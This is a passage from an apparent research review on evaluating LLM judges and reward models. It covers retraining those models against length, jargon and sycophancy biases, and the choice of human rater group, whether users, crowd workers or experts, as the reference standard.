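Retraining clearly improved the results only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models already favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so training them to penalize these features could move them further from human choices. Matching the human average also doesn't ensure agreement on individual pairs. For length, retraining moved the models' skew much closer to the human figure, but their choices still differed from people's on nearly as many pairs as before.

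In the new examples, the answer with the feature always loses, which could teach a model to avoid the feature even where it helps. Adding examples in which the better answer has a useful list or a necessary technical term would reduce this risk. The experiment also retrained only reward models, so it does not show whether the method would work on a prompted judge.

### Whose judgment to use as the standard

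Users, crowd workers and experts apply different criteria when they choose between two responses. A user on Chatbot Arena knows what they wanted from the answer but may have no reason to check its facts. A crowd worker judges an answer to somebody else's question, often quickly. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, expected crowd workers to finish their study in three to four minutes. An expert is more likely to find a subtle mistake but may care less whether a beginner can follow the explanation.

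These differences can change how biased a judge appears. A judge that prefers long answers would seem normal compared with the raters in *AlpacaFarm* but biased compared with the researchers in the citation study. The two studies also used different questions and answers, which explains some of the contrast.

When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a well-written explanation may have swayed them. Labels collected after people have seen the judge's reasoning are therefore weaker evidence that the judge is right than labels collected before.

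Human raters can still disagree when they use a detailed rubric. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three raters, all students of Korean language and literature, gave to 30 essays using 16 criteria. On average, essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher on a 100-point scale than students' essays. Spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the difference. The students' essays did better on creative content, but the raters agreed much less about creativity than about the total score. The total from this rubric could therefore be reliable but a poor guide to which essay is more creative.

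Unwritten human preferences are not necessarily superficial. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions, such as journal and conference acceptances and reader votes for stories. They compared predictions from written criteria with predictions from models that also learned directly from the texts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in mathematics, coding, journalism and law, but less in creative writing and peer review. The remainder may include qualities that experienced readers recognise but struggle to describe. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant cues but do not claim that everything left over is tacit knowledge.

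Human choice is the right standard when a guideline concerns what a particular group of readers will prefer. The raters should come from that group and see the answers as those readers would. When the guideline concerns accuracy, a quick vote is a poor standard because a confident tone can mislead the raters. They need either an official answer or enough time, relevant expertise and access to sources.

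To help separate a judge's inherited cues from its own, two groups of people could label the same pairs of answers. One group would choose the answer they liked, and the other would apply the guideline and check the facts. If the judge regularly agreed with the first group when the two disagreed, its verdicts would match readers' preferences rather than the guideline. Human taste could not explain the judge's verdicts if it regularly rejected the answer both groups chose.
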